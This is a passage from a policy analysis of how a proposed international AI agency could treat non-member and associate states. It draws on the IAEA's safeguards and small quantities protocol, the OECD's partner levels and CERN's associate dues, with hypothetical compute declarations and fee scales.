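Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a state's main burden is running a competent regulator. A government that lacked the staff could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for it, but would remain responsible for legal penalties. This would spare the state the cost of building and updating its own technical agency, and might get it certified sooner. It is one of the few features in these proposals that a small country would probably want for its own sake. Trager and colleagues expect participation to be cheap for developing countries, but do not set a scale of fees.

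Some states might follow an agency's rules without any formal status. Ho and colleagues point out that many countries adopt FATF standards without being full members because they think it is in their interest. This gives some support to a design with adherents, but FATF can also publicly list countries that perform poorly, so the example does not show how many states would follow AI rules if ignoring them had no consequences.

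### Who would decide

The Executive Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with two members, the United States and China. They would appoint the director-general, set policy and the budget, and decide everything by consensus. Any party could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but both Council members would have to approve it, so only they could block inspections on their own territory. The coalition's technical body would also pass everything it learned, including about other parties, to those two governments.

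Article XIV would let ordinary parties recommend amendments, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt". The Council's own amendments would take effect as soon as its members agreed, so an ordinary party could be bound by a rule it had opposed. This cannot happen under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Ordinary parties could attend a review conference every three years, and the Council might invite them to join a debate and see sensitive information. Even the WHO's associates have more formal power, because they can vote in committees.

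Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that every additional veto would make it harder to change a threshold quickly, and that no agreement of this kind would work without the two leading AI powers. Both points are reasonable, but they do not explain why ordinary parties should have no vote on less urgent matters, such as the rules for admitting new Council members. The draft allows the Council to grow but sets no criteria for a seat, and the commentary leaves those criteria to negotiation.

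Trager and colleagues would give outsiders a more secure place. Their board would include states with frontier AI, states without it, and representatives of technical and civil society groups. Some seats could go to whichever countries had the most advanced AI industries at the time, an idea they take from the IAEA. A country could then gain influence as its industry grew, without persuading the existing leaders to admit it. But the agency would also reward states for building the systems it was supposed to restrain, although a board seat is probably a minor motive next to the commercial ones.

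Belfield leaves open how voting would work. The plan also includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. This could create a conflict of interest, because the same governments might own the largest AI project and oversee its inspection.

### Which proposals define a lower tier

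| Proposal | What access depends on | Say for states outside the core | Status short of full membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Membership, then continued compliance | Recommendations, review conferences, debates by invitation | None named, though ordinary parties have no vote |
| Trager and colleagues | Compliance, shown by a certificate | Some board seats | Undefined |
| Belfield | Compliance with safeguards | Left open | Undefined, apart from the idea of limited chips |
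| Ho and colleagues | Need in one version, participation in another | Left open | Undefined |
| Adan and colleagues | Membership tier | Working groups; associates may follow decisions | Associate and observer |

Only the last of these proposals, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, sets out lower tiers in any detail. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, shortly before the network's first meeting. Countries with an established safety institute would be core members, who would vote, lead working groups and see all shared resources. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who would join working groups, see some of the resources and follow some decisions without a vote. Other governments, international organisations, universities or companies could be observers, who would contribute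 to particular projects. The network has not adopted these tiers.

Adan and colleagues would also give associate status to countries that have serious safety programmes but that core members do not trust, China above all. This puts two very different groups in one tier. A country with a new programme needs training and a clear route to core membership, which it could earn by setting up an institute. China already has the expertise, and setting up an institute would not remove the core members' reasons for distrusting it. The agency would therefore find it hard to write an honest rule for promotion that covered both.

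Another option is to admit Chinese institutions, but not the Chinese government, as observers. Adan and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Lab, a governance institute at Tsinghua University, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank inside a government ministry. Their proposal starts with fixed-length projects, so that a failed collaboration would end on its own. This seems a sensible way to share testing methods. It could not substitute for a state's participation in an agency that conducts inspections, because a laboratory cannot commit its government to anything.

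China's position varies more than any other country's across these proposals. It is one of the two governments in charge in the draft by Scher and colleagues, probably absent from Belfield's agency, and at most an associate in the network that Adan and colleagues describe. Which states count as outsiders therefore depends on whom the founders include in the core.

Leaving a status undefined can cause problems, as Taiwan's case shows. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their treaty and accept inspections without becoming a party, much as it does with the IAEA, but they do not specify what it would receive in return. Read literally, Article I would forbid non-parties from operating advanced chip factories, yet one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Any real agreement would need a clause giving Taiwan the permissions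 of a party as well as the duties.

### The political calls of 2026

Politicians and company leaders have since made broader proposals, with less detail about states outside the core. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum that would give technology to participants who follow its rules. Like certification, this ties access to compliance, but participants would have to trust the United States to judge compliance fairly and to keep providing the technology after an election.

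In September, 22 countries and the European Commission signed a Finnish and Norwegian call on AI governance. The United States and China did not. Without the two dominant powers, a group like this could more easily agree on equal votes, but it would have much less to offer in return for compliance, because those two countries hold most of the computing power.

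## Separating safety duties from membership: the IAEA

The IAEA, the nuclear body in Vienna on which Belfield and others model their proposals, lets a state join without accepting safeguards or accept safeguards without joining. A state becomes a member by accepting the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute. It accepts safeguards, which check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, by concluding a separate agreement.

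On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA director general's yearly report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The IAEA had 180 members that September (IAEA, 2025). At least 11 states had therefore agreed to safeguards without being members.

Two treaties allow the IAEA to inspect states that are not members. The Statute, which *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints, lets the IAEA apply safeguards to a state's nuclear activities at that state's request, whether or not it is a member. The NPT obliges its parties without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. For these states the duty comes from the NPT, and the IAEA supplies the inspectors. An AI agency that wanted to inspect non-members would need a similar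 source for the duty, such as a separate treaty or a condition attached to chip sales.

Andorra has safeguards duties but no seat at the IAEA. IAEA (2026) still listed it as a non-member in November 2026. According to *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), it has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2010 and an additional protocol since 2011. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Because these agreements are binding, Andorra is under a firmer duty than an adherent to an export-control group.

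### What non-members may do at the General Conference

Every IAEA member has one vote in the annual General Conference. Rule 30 of the *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference*, as amended to 1989, requires the IAEA to invite any non-member state that belongs to the UN or one of its specialised agencies. These states may take part without a vote "on matters of direct concern to them". The rules do not define direct concern, but the presiding officer controls who speaks and would presumably settle doubtful cases.

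A non-member state such as Andorra cannot put anything on the agenda. Members, the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN can, and a specialised agency such as the WHO can propose items for the provisional agenda. Under the rules, the director general must send the provisional agenda to members and to listed organisations, but does not have to send it to non-member states.

A right to speak in the General Conference may be enough for a government that only wants to follow events, especially as most meetings are public. It is less useful to a government under inspection, because the Board approves safeguards agreements and revises their standard texts, and the right does not extend to Board meetings.

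### Seats and safeguards in other combinations

| Jurisdiction | Seat at the IAEA | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra | None, but may attend | All nuclear material |
| Palestine | Observer | All nuclear material, since July 2023 |
| North Korea | None since 1994 | Agreement apparently still in force, but no inspections |
| Taiwan | None | Inspected under special arrangements |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Full member | Only particular items and facilities |
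| The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT | Full member | Only selected facilities, by their own offer |

Palestine has more rights than Rule 30 would give it. The Palestine Liberation Organization became an observer in 1976, and a 1998 resolution let Palestine join the general debate, speak on any item in plenary meetings, co-sponsor draft resolutions and reply to other delegations. In September 2023, two months after its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect, the General Conference voted 92 to 5, with 21 abstentions, to call it the State of Palestine and give it further rights. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninth Meeting* (2023), the new rights apply only while Palestine chairs a group of states, and Egypt, which introduced the resolution, stressed that Palestine would remain an observer.

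Several delegations linked Palestine's duties to its rights. Indonesia argued that fuller rights would help Palestine carry out its safeguards agreement, and South Africa cited Palestine's treaty commitments as evidence of responsible conduct. Israel replied that the resolution would be purely declaratory, and the United States added that only the Board could decide who attended Board meetings. By then Palestine had been an observer for 47 years and had taken on the same basic safeguards duty as most members, but it still had no vote.

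North Korea's safeguards agreement seems to have stayed in force after the country left the IAEA in 1994, during a dispute over what inspectors could see. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but 191 states had agreements in force in June 2025, and no new agreement had taken effect in between. Japan's nuclear research agency, JAEA, notes that the figure of 190 excludes North Korea, so North Korea is almost certainly the additional state.

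This has not brought inspectors back. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the year's aims. North Korea also announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, though the legal effect of this is still contested, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Separate agreements can therefore stop a state from ending its duties simply by leaving the agency, but they cannot make it admit inspectors. An AI agency would have the same problem unless it could also cut off something the state needed, as Belfield's chip agreement would.

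The IAEA's careful wording lets it inspect Taiwan without counting it as a state. In the director general's report, a footnote to the 191 states with agreements reads "And Taiwan, China", and another disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any territory. The Statute also allows the IAEA to apply safeguards to an arrangement between two or more parties at their request, and much of the inspection in Taiwan takes place under the 1971 agreement, to which the United States is a party. An AI agency could copy both the wording and the provision for safeguards on request. Taiwan would still have less of a voice than Andorra, because Rule 30 covers only states in the UN or its specialised agencies.

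India, Israel and Pakistan have the reverse arrangement. They vote as full members but have only item-specific safeguards agreements, which cover particular material, equipment and facilities. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the system these agreements follow, which the IAEA adopted in 1965, before the NPT existed. For these three countries, the IAEA could conclude only that the items under safeguards in 2024 had remained in peaceful use.

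Israel, India and Pakistan can all vote on safeguards that other countries must accept. On the afternoon when members debated Palestine's status, they also voted on a resolution about safeguards in the Middle East. Israel cast the only vote against one paragraph of the resolution, India abstained and Pakistan voted in favour. Palestine could not vote, although it had accepted the comprehensive safeguards that Israel refuses. By 1988 the General Conference was already asking Israel to accept safeguards on all its facilities, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025), and Israel has still not accepted them.

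This arrangement keeps three states with nuclear weapons in regular contact with the inspectors, and those states might have left if membership had required comprehensive safeguards. But other governments can learn little from a state's membership about what it has agreed to. If an AI agency let the United States or China join on similar terms, it would need to publish each member's duties beside its name. Otherwise, buyers and neighbours could mistake membership for a clean inspection record.

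### The benefits reserved for members

Article XI of the Statute allows any member to ask the IAEA for help with a peaceful nuclear project. The IAEA can help the member obtain nuclear material, equipment and services, and look for outside finance. The Board considers each request and may send experts to examine the project. The IAEA acts as a go-between when one member supplies another, and it promotes the exchange of scientific information among members. It may not make this help subject to political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the Statute.

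Non-members have no matching right to ask for help. But the Statute gives the IAEA some broader tasks, such as encouraging peaceful research throughout the world, so the agency can help them when it chooses. Palestine appears to have benefited from this. Egypt's delegate said Palestine's new name would also apply in documents on the technical cooperation programme, which suggests that Palestine already took part in it.

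Assistance is probably much of the reason membership appeals to states without reactors. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly Western states, 146 members had taken part in technical cooperation by May 2024, including 35 of the least developed countries. The 146 were about four-fifths of the membership.

An AI agency could follow the same plan by asking every state to accept some safety duties and reserving training or computing time for members. This would give states a reason to join without making inspection depend on membership. However, it would be hard to defend to a poor non-member, which would have the duties but none of the assistance. It would be fairer to give every state under safeguards the training and software it needs to make its declarations. Help with building a national AI programme could still be reserved for members. The IAEA already gives non-members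 a little help with safeguards, since it consults them about concluding and updating their agreements.

### How the IAEA ranks its own members

Article IV of the Statute bases the IAEA on "the sovereign equality of all its members", but Article VI gives some members a much better chance of a seat on the Board, which carries out most of the organisation's functions and recommends its budget.

Each year the outgoing Board gives ten seats on the new Board to the members it judges "most advanced" in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It also adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Five of these seats go to Latin America, four each to Africa and Western Europe, three to Eastern Europe, two to the Middle East and South Asia, and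 one each to the Far East and to South East Asia and the Pacific. The remaining two rotate among some of these regions.

Elected states cannot normally serve two terms in a row in the same category. The Statute sets no such limit on designated states, so a country that stays near the top in nuclear technology can keep its seat indefinitely. The Statute also sets no numerical test for "most advanced", so the Board decides, and these countries already sit on it. Ranking countries in AI would also require judgement. Computing power can be counted, but a country could be strong in computing power and weak in models, so somebody would have to decide how much each counts.

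A few members have no realistic path to the Board because its elected seats go to regions and they belong to no regional group. They can vote for others, but no group can put them forward, and they complain that this contradicts the equality in Article IV. An amendment that the General Conference approved in 1999 would enlarge the Board and assign every member to a region. Two-thirds of the members must accept it, which meant 120 states in June 2025. According to the IAEA, only 68 had done so by then, including four in the previous two years. At that rate, reaching 120 would take another 26 years, and the target rises as new members join.

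A full member of the IAEA can therefore have less chance of holding office than the word "member" implies. An AI agency's drafters could easily avoid this problem by placing every state in an electoral group when it joins, or by leaving a few seats open to candidates from anywhere. Correcting the omission later would probably require the consent of states that benefit from it.

### The small quantities protocol

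More than half of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have very little nuclear material and use a lighter version of the rules, called the small quantities protocol. The IAEA standardised it in 1974 to spare these states, and its own inspectors, procedures that would serve little purpose. The protocol reduces a state's safeguards duties without changing its standing in the agency, and both members and non-members use it.

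The protocol has limits on material. A state may have no more than:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, after an adjustment for enrichment;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium of more than 0.5% enrichment;
- 20 tonnes of more heavily depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

The adjustment makes uranium count for more as it becomes more useful for weapons. At 20% enrichment and above, the counted weight is the real weight multiplied by the enrichment. Below 20%, the formula is:

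counted weight = real weight × 5 × (enrichment)²

For reactor fuel enriched to 5%, the formula gives 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, so 80 kilograms of fuel count as 1 kilogram. For weapons material enriched to 90%, the limit is about 1.1 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so the 1-kilogram limit is well below the dangerous amount.

The original text suspended most of the detailed safeguards procedures. A state did not have to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, and the IAEA could not use its right to inspect. The state still had to keep its material in peaceful use and give notice before exceeding the limits, or six months before bringing nuclear material into a facility.

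A state qualified for the original protocol by having little nuclear material, but the protocol suspended the initial report and the inspections that could have confirmed this. In 2005 the Board decided that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text. The revised protocol restores the initial report and the right to inspect. A state must also tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and it cannot use the protocol if it has a facility or plans one. Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* describes the result as fewer suspended provisions and stronger procedures for declarations and inspections.

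The Board could not impose the new text, because each state had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. Twenty years later, on 30 June 2025, 86 states were using the revised text and 13 were still using the original. Five had switched in the previous 12 months (Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia). Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol altogether. In June 2026 the EU was still urging the remaining states to act.

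The IAEA has recently put more pressure on these states. Since its statement for 2024, it has drawn no safeguards conclusion for states on the original text, so they lose the yearly finding that their material remains in peaceful use. This does some harm to their reputations, and the IAEA can do it without anyone's consent. It is too early to say whether the new policy caused the recent changes, some of which came before the IAEA published that statement.

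Requiring consent protects states that have no vote. Andorra has no part in the Board's decisions, but the Board could not rewrite Andorra's agreement without the country's signature, and Andorra accepted the revised text in 2013. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, by contrast, changes could bind ordinary parties that opposed them. The IAEA's approach is fairer to outsiders, but it left a known weakness in place for two decades.

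### A hypothetical light declaration for AI

An AI agency could adapt the revised protocol for states below a compute threshold. The following case is hypothetical. A country has 400 advanced AI chips, divided between two universities. The threshold is 1,000 advanced chips in one data centre, or a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The country signs a light declaration, which it can do whether or not it joins the agency, and every January its government sends in a page or two covering:

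- how many advanced chips the country has, and where;
- the largest training run of the past year;
- any large data centre that the government has approved;
- any large amount of computing power that its companies and universities rent abroad.

The country also gives notice before it crosses the threshold. This notice should be due when the government approves the data centre, and no later than six months before the chips arrive. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 days, so a notice sent when training began would give inspectors almost no time. In 2005, the IAEA similarly moved the duty to report a new facility to an earlier point, the decision to build.

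The agency would keep the right to ask questions and make visits, even if it seldom used that right with a country of this size. Without it, the agency could not check that a state belonged below the threshold, which was the flaw in the original protocol. Once the new data centre opened, the full safeguards would apply without another negotiation.

The declaration should also expire, perhaps after three years, and the country would renew it on the text then in force. If it did not renew, it would owe the full declarations instead. Outdated versions could then stay in force for three years at most, not 20, and the country could still refuse a new text by accepting the heavier duties. A small ministry might miss the deadline by accident, so the agency would need to send reminders and allow a grace period of some months.

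The burden on the country would be light, perhaps a few days of one official's time each year. The agency would learn roughly where the world's smaller stocks of advanced chips are and which are about to become large.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A country cannot bring home plutonium made in a reactor abroad without moving material that inspectors can count. But a company in a country with no advanced chips can rent thousands of them in another country and train a model there. A declaration limited to domestic hardware would not reveal this, so the hypothetical form includes a question about renting. However, a government may not know what its companies rent, or may prefer not to say.

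The country that hosts the data centre is better placed to report such use. It could require cloud companies to identify large customers and pass the totals to the agency. But a customer could rent 300 chips in each of four countries, and no single host would see that the total exceeded the 1,000-chip threshold. The agency would have to combine the hosts' reports, so even states with small data centres would have to submit them. Training one model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place, so this gap may be manageable for now.

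The copying of model weights is a deeper problem. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant should hold with what it does hold, and missing material is a warning. They can also seal containers and monitor them with cameras. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). When somebody copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, so nothing is missing. The recipient also needs far less computing power to run the model than its developer needed to train it. A country could therefore stay below the threshold every year and still have a dangerous model.

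The agency could use a light declaration to ask whether a country holds restricted weights, but it could do little to check the answer. It would do better to concentrate on security at the companies that train the models, most of which are in states above the threshold. Neither measure would work for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agency would have to act before those models are released, and the compute of the countries that later use them would hardly matter.

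Thresholds also become outdated faster in AI. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1974, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If, for illustration, training became twice as efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after five years would achieve what had required 3.2 × 10²⁵ at the start. A fixed threshold would then exempt models as capable as some it had originally covered. Lowering the threshold every year would keep the risk constant but would cover more universities and smaller countries, many of which had signed up on the understanding that they would have very few obligations.

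The IAEA has a second method that depends less on a fixed quantity. For some states with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, its analysts estimate how long the state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each possible route. They class a route as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if two to five, and long term if more than five. The IAEA checks shorter routes more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of field checks stayed the same or fell.

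An AI agency could similarly estimate how long a country would need to train or obtain a dangerous model, given the chips it owns, the computing power it could rent and the weights it could copy. In principle, this would deal with all three problems, but renting and copying could give almost every country a short route, and the estimates would then do little to show inspectors where to go. The IAEA also had help from experts from 13 countries and the European Commission in setting standard times for nuclear processes, which change slowly. Comparable figures for AI might be out of date within months.

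A published threshold seems the better basis for the light declaration because a small state can tell in advance what it will have to do. The threshold would be reviewed every year, and states would have time to adjust before a lower figure applied. Countries without a vote should at least get a formal hearing in that review, since changing one number could move them from a two-page form to full inspection.

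## Setting rights and dues: the OECD and CERN

The IAEA separates safety duties from membership, but a state that joins still receives most of its other rights as one package. The OECD grants rights by subject, so a non-member state can help run one committee, speak in another and have no access to a third. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its associates a reduced version of the full set of membership rights, and the extent of those rights depends largely on what they pay.

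### Three levels, granted committee by committee

The OECD calls any non-member that takes part in its committees a Partner. Under the rules in OECD (2022), each main committee draws up a Participation Plan, which lists the Partners it wants and assigns each to one of three levels. Partners at the Associate level share in a committee's decisions, unlike associates of most other organisations.

| | Invitee | Participant | Associate |
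|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The Council clears the state once, and the committee then invites it when it likes | The Council approves, sometimes without a discussion | The Council approves, always after a discussion in its External Relations Committee |
| Meetings | One at a time, sometimes for certain items only; nothing confidential | All meetings, except confidential discussions | All meetings, except on new OECD members and on legal instruments it has not adopted itself |
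| Speaking | If the chair allows it | Speaks and proposes agenda items | As members do |
| Decisions and office | None | None | Shares in decisions and can hold office |
| Commitment | To attend and contribute | To work actively and supply information; follows only the decisions it expressly accepts | To meet the committee's policy standards, adopt named legal instruments and supply statistics; follows decisions unless it states otherwise |
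| Annual fee per committee, 2026 | None | €14,100 | €26,700 or €67,400 |

The rules have no separate list of documents for each level, so a state's access to papers presumably follows its access to the discussions.

The Council approves Participation Plans by mutual agreement, so one member can keep a state out. A committee can add an Invitee or a Participant faster by notifying the members, and the change goes through unless a member asks within 15 days for more time or a discussion. A state may also apply itself, but one member's objection within 15 days ends the application. In an AI agency, the same rule would let any member keep out a rival.

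An Associate must pay and also meet the committee's policy standards. The committee assesses the state's policies and names the legal instruments that the state must adopt. The Associate can then take part in decisions and serve on the bureau, the small group that steers the committee. It can also opt out of a decision by stating that it does not accept it. This works well enough for economic advice, but it would be dangerous for a limit on training runs, because a state could help write the limit and then decline to follow it.

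None of the three levels gives a state a seat on the Council or its standing committees, so an Associate can shape a text in committee but cannot vote when the Council adopts it.

The OECD raises the fees each year with French inflation and charges large and small economies the same amount. The fees are minor sums for most governments, which probably spend more on the staff needed to follow a committee properly. The committee keeps the part of each Associate's fee that exceeds the Participant fee, and the rest goes to the OECD's general budget. At 2026 rates, a committee on the higher fee keeps €53,300 a year from each Associate, and one on the lower fee keeps €12,600. Committees therefore have a financial reason to move states up to Associate status, although the Associate fee may put some states off.

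The OECD can also vary its fees with the work involved. Associates in its AI partnership, GPAI, pay €20,500. Eight countries, including Ecuador and Guatemala, are Associates in an OECD survey of public trust, where they pay nothing but have to supply data and share the results. An AI agency could similarly give states that report AI incidents a free seat on the committee that studies the reports.

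### What Key Partner status adds

Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa are the OECD's Key Partners. In May 2007 ministers from the member countries called for closer cooperation with the five "with a view to possible membership", and the Council later gave them their present title.

The main legal benefit of Key Partner status is that a committee can invite the state as an Invitee or a Participant without asking the Council first. A Key Partner still needs the Council's approval to become an Associate. At each level, it has the same rights and pays the same fee as any other state. The OECD expects every committee to engage with all five Key Partners. It also includes them in its economic surveys and databases and agrees programmes of work with some of them, such as the one that South Africa signed in July 2023, according to OECD (2024).

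Another rule is meant to stop committees from leaving a state at the lowest level out of habit. If a committee has regularly invited a state for four years or more and does not propose it as a Participant, it must explain why in the Participation Plan. The rule seems to have little effect. The OECD's *Participation Plan* for the Economic and Development Review Committee, which examines national economies, lists no Associates, and its only Participant is Russia, whose participation the Council suspended in March 2022. China, India and South Africa have been Invitees since March 2013. The published plan does not explain why they have not been proposed as Participants, though the committee would have to explain this only if it had invited them regularly.

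### Counting invitations

The OECD's two sets of figures on the five countries do not form a single series because they count different things. The *Progress Report on Enhanced Engagement* (2011), whose figures suggest great success, counts the committees and other bodies that invited each country as an ad hoc observer, meaning for particular meetings. *The Secretary-General's Report to Ministers on Global Relations* (2021) counts standing seats and legal instruments.

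| Key Partner | Bodies that sent ad hoc invitations, 2007/08 | The same, 2010/11 | Associate seats, 2021 | Participant seats, 2021 | OECD legal instruments adopted by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 13 | 43 | 14 | 23 | 99 |
| China | 21 | 60 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| India | 14 | 59 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Indonesia | 6 | 57 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| South Africa | 12 | 44 | 6 | 20 | 23 |

Invitations to all five countries at least doubled in three years, and Indonesia's rose more than ninefold. But the OECD sent the invitations, so they reflect its interest in the countries more than the countries' interest in it. It did not systematically record attendance. The 2011 report describes attendance at the Economic and Development Review Committee as "spotty" and notes that some governments lacked the capacity to take part. Others stayed away from work on subjects in which they mattered a great deal. China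 did little in the work on fisheries, and Brazil was reluctant to join the work on the environment.

The invitation count is even misleading as a ranking of engagement. China received the most ad hoc invitations in 2010/11 and Brazil the fewest, but Brazil had less need of them because it was already a regular observer in 16 committees or working parties and a full participant in five. China was a regular observer in only two, and the OECD judged its engagement relatively low.

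The 2021 figures are a better guide to commitment, because a standing seat usually costs money and adopting a legal instrument places demands on a government's policy. By these measures Brazil, which had applied for membership in 2017, was far ahead of the others, and China had adopted the fewest instruments of the five. The seat counts are somewhat high because they include membership of related bodies such as the OECD Development Centre.

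Partners do not always accept formal invitations. In April 2021, they had accepted 306 of the 382 valid invitations to become a Participant or an Associate. (The OECD also gives 306 as the number of invitations held by 19 leading partner countries, so one of the two figures may be wrong.) Neither set of data shows whether any of these countries changed a decision. An AI agency that wanted to know whether its lower tiers worked would have to record attendance, proposals and changes to drafts from the start.

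The 2011 report also found that the five countries and the committees had little interest in new regular observerships and seemed to prefer either ad hoc invitations or full participation. The OECD replaced its rules in 2012. By 2021 the five countries held 62 seats at the new middle level, Participant, but Brazil and South Africa held 43 of them. A middle tier that requires a fee and steady work but gives no say in decisions may appeal to only a few states.

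### Benefits that follow payment at CERN

CERN's governing council created associate membership in June 2010, when it opened the laboratory to states from every region (CERN Courier, 2010). CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 full members and 11 associates: Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. The newest associates are Ireland, which joined in October 2025 (CERN, 2025), and Chile, which joined in April 2026 (CERN, 2026).

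CERN's full members pay in proportion to national income. A regular associate pays at least 10% of what it would owe as a full member, subject to a minimum. CERN set that minimum at 1 million Swiss francs in 2019 and has indexed it to its costs since 2020. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) says that states preparing for full membership start at 25% or more, and that their share then rises. When negotiating the exact amount, CERN now also considers how many of its users come from the state's universities.

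CERN's agreement with Cyprus, which the two sides signed in August 2025 and Cyprus ratified in July 2026, ties the country's benefits closely to its contribution. Cypriot nationals can apply for staff posts, but only on contracts of limited duration, and Cypriot firms can bid for CERN's contracts. The combined yearly value of those posts and contracts should not exceed Cyprus's contribution. If an associate paid 2 million francs and its nationals' posts cost 1.2 million, for example, its firms could win work worth up to 800,000 francs, though CERN does not promise that an associate will get back what it pays. CERN tracks the total, and when it nears or passes the ceiling, CERN can stop the country's firms from bidding and its nationals from applying until the figure falls.

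An associate also gets a limited place in CERN's government. Cyprus may attend the council except at closed meetings, and may ask to speak but may not vote. It is an observer in the Scientific Policy Committee, and in the Finance Committee it has the same rights as in the council. If Cyprus gives an opinion on a matter that goes to a formal vote in the Finance Committee, the committee must record it and send it to the council with its recommendation. An AI agency would lose almost nothing by copying this rule, which would at least ensure that the voting members received the associates' objections.

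In exchange, Cyprus accepts CERN's rules and the decisions of its governing bodies, without the kind of opt-out that an OECD Associate has. CERN reviews an associate's status about every five years, and its council may suspend an associate's benefits if it falls a full year behind on its payments.

In 2026, India pays CERN 18.9 million francs as an associate, more than 11 of the 25 full members do, but has no vote. The associates together pay 44 million francs, about 3.5% of all contributions, not counting Chile, which is not yet on the contribution scale. CERN evidently did not create associate status to fund itself, and its finances would allow it to give associates a larger say if its members wished.

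The minimum payment is hardest on small countries. Estonia pays about 2.1 million francs as a full member. A tenth of that would be about 210,000, but as an associate it would owe at least 1 million, nearly half of what it pays now, and would have no vote and only limited access to jobs and contracts.

Scientists can work at CERN even if their country has no formal status there. More than 600 institutes and universities use its facilities, and in 2017 about 40% of the people working on its largest accelerator came from non-member states. Their institutes and funding agencies sign agreements for each experiment that set out the money, equipment or staff they will contribute. The United States takes part in this way, although it is only an observer. Associate dues therefore buy access to jobs, contracts and council meetings more than use of the machines. People who propose a "CERN for AI" with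 shared computing for its members should take this into account.

### A hypothetical scale of dues

Suppose an AI agency has an annual budget of $200 million and divides it among its full members by national income. One state's full share is 2%, and associates pay a tenth of their full share:

full member's dues = $200 million × 0.02 = $4 million

associate's dues = $4 million × 0.1 = $400,000

The state would save $3.6 million a year by choosing associate status. If the agency also adopted CERN's ceiling, the state's staff posts and contracts could be worth up to $400,000 in total. Employing two of its specialists at a cost of $150,000 each would leave $100,000 for contracts with its companies.

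Other members would have to cover the difference. If 20 states, each with a 2% share, all chose to be associates, together they would pay $8 million instead of $80 million. The remaining members would have to pay $192 million instead of $120 million, so each of their bills would rise by 60%. A member with a 2% share would then owe $6.4 million and could save $6 million by becoming an associate itself, so each state that switched would give the rest a stronger incentive to do the same.

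CERN avoids this problem partly because a member that stepped down to associate status would lose its vote and much of its firms' access to CERN contracts. An AI agency that mainly writes and checks rules would have fewer contracts to withhold. It could instead offer the discount only to states below a certain income, or raise an associate's rate every few years.

A minimum payment can even make associate status more expensive than full membership. With a floor of $1 million, a state whose full share was 0.1% would owe $200,000 as a member but $1 million as an associate. CERN's floor was about 0.08% of what its full members now pay in total. A floor set at that proportion would be $160,000, so this state would save only $40,000 by giving up its vote. For small states, it would be simpler to drop the floor or to offer cheap full membership, as WAICO does.

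### Matching the model to the work

The OECD's approach suits committees that write standards. Adding another government puts little burden on such a committee, and a standard becomes more useful as more countries apply it, so there is no good reason to ration seats by payment. The committee mainly needs participants with expertise, data and a willingness to use the result, which is roughly what the OECD asks of its Associates. An agency that decides on participation separately for each committee can also work with a state on one subject while excluding it from another. For example, China could be an Associate in a committee on reporting incidents but have no seat in one on the security of model weights.

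The OECD's approval procedure would work less well in an AI agency. The OECD's members are mostly allies, and although each has a veto, they have not kept the five Key Partners out. In an agency that included both the United States and China, each could block the other's friends from every committee. Approval by a two-thirds vote would be safer. The agency should also have few committees, because a small ministry could follow only a handful of the 38 committees and similar bodies that the OECD lists as open to non-members.

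Shared computing is closer to CERN's situation, because two countries cannot use the same hour of computing time. Tying time to dues is easy to understand and gives richer states a reason to pay. On its own, however, it would give the least time to the states with the least computing power, which are the most likely to join for that benefit. The agency could reserve perhaps a fifth of the capacity for poorer states and divide the rest according to dues. It could also let research teams earn time by contributing equipment or staff, as CERN's experiments do.

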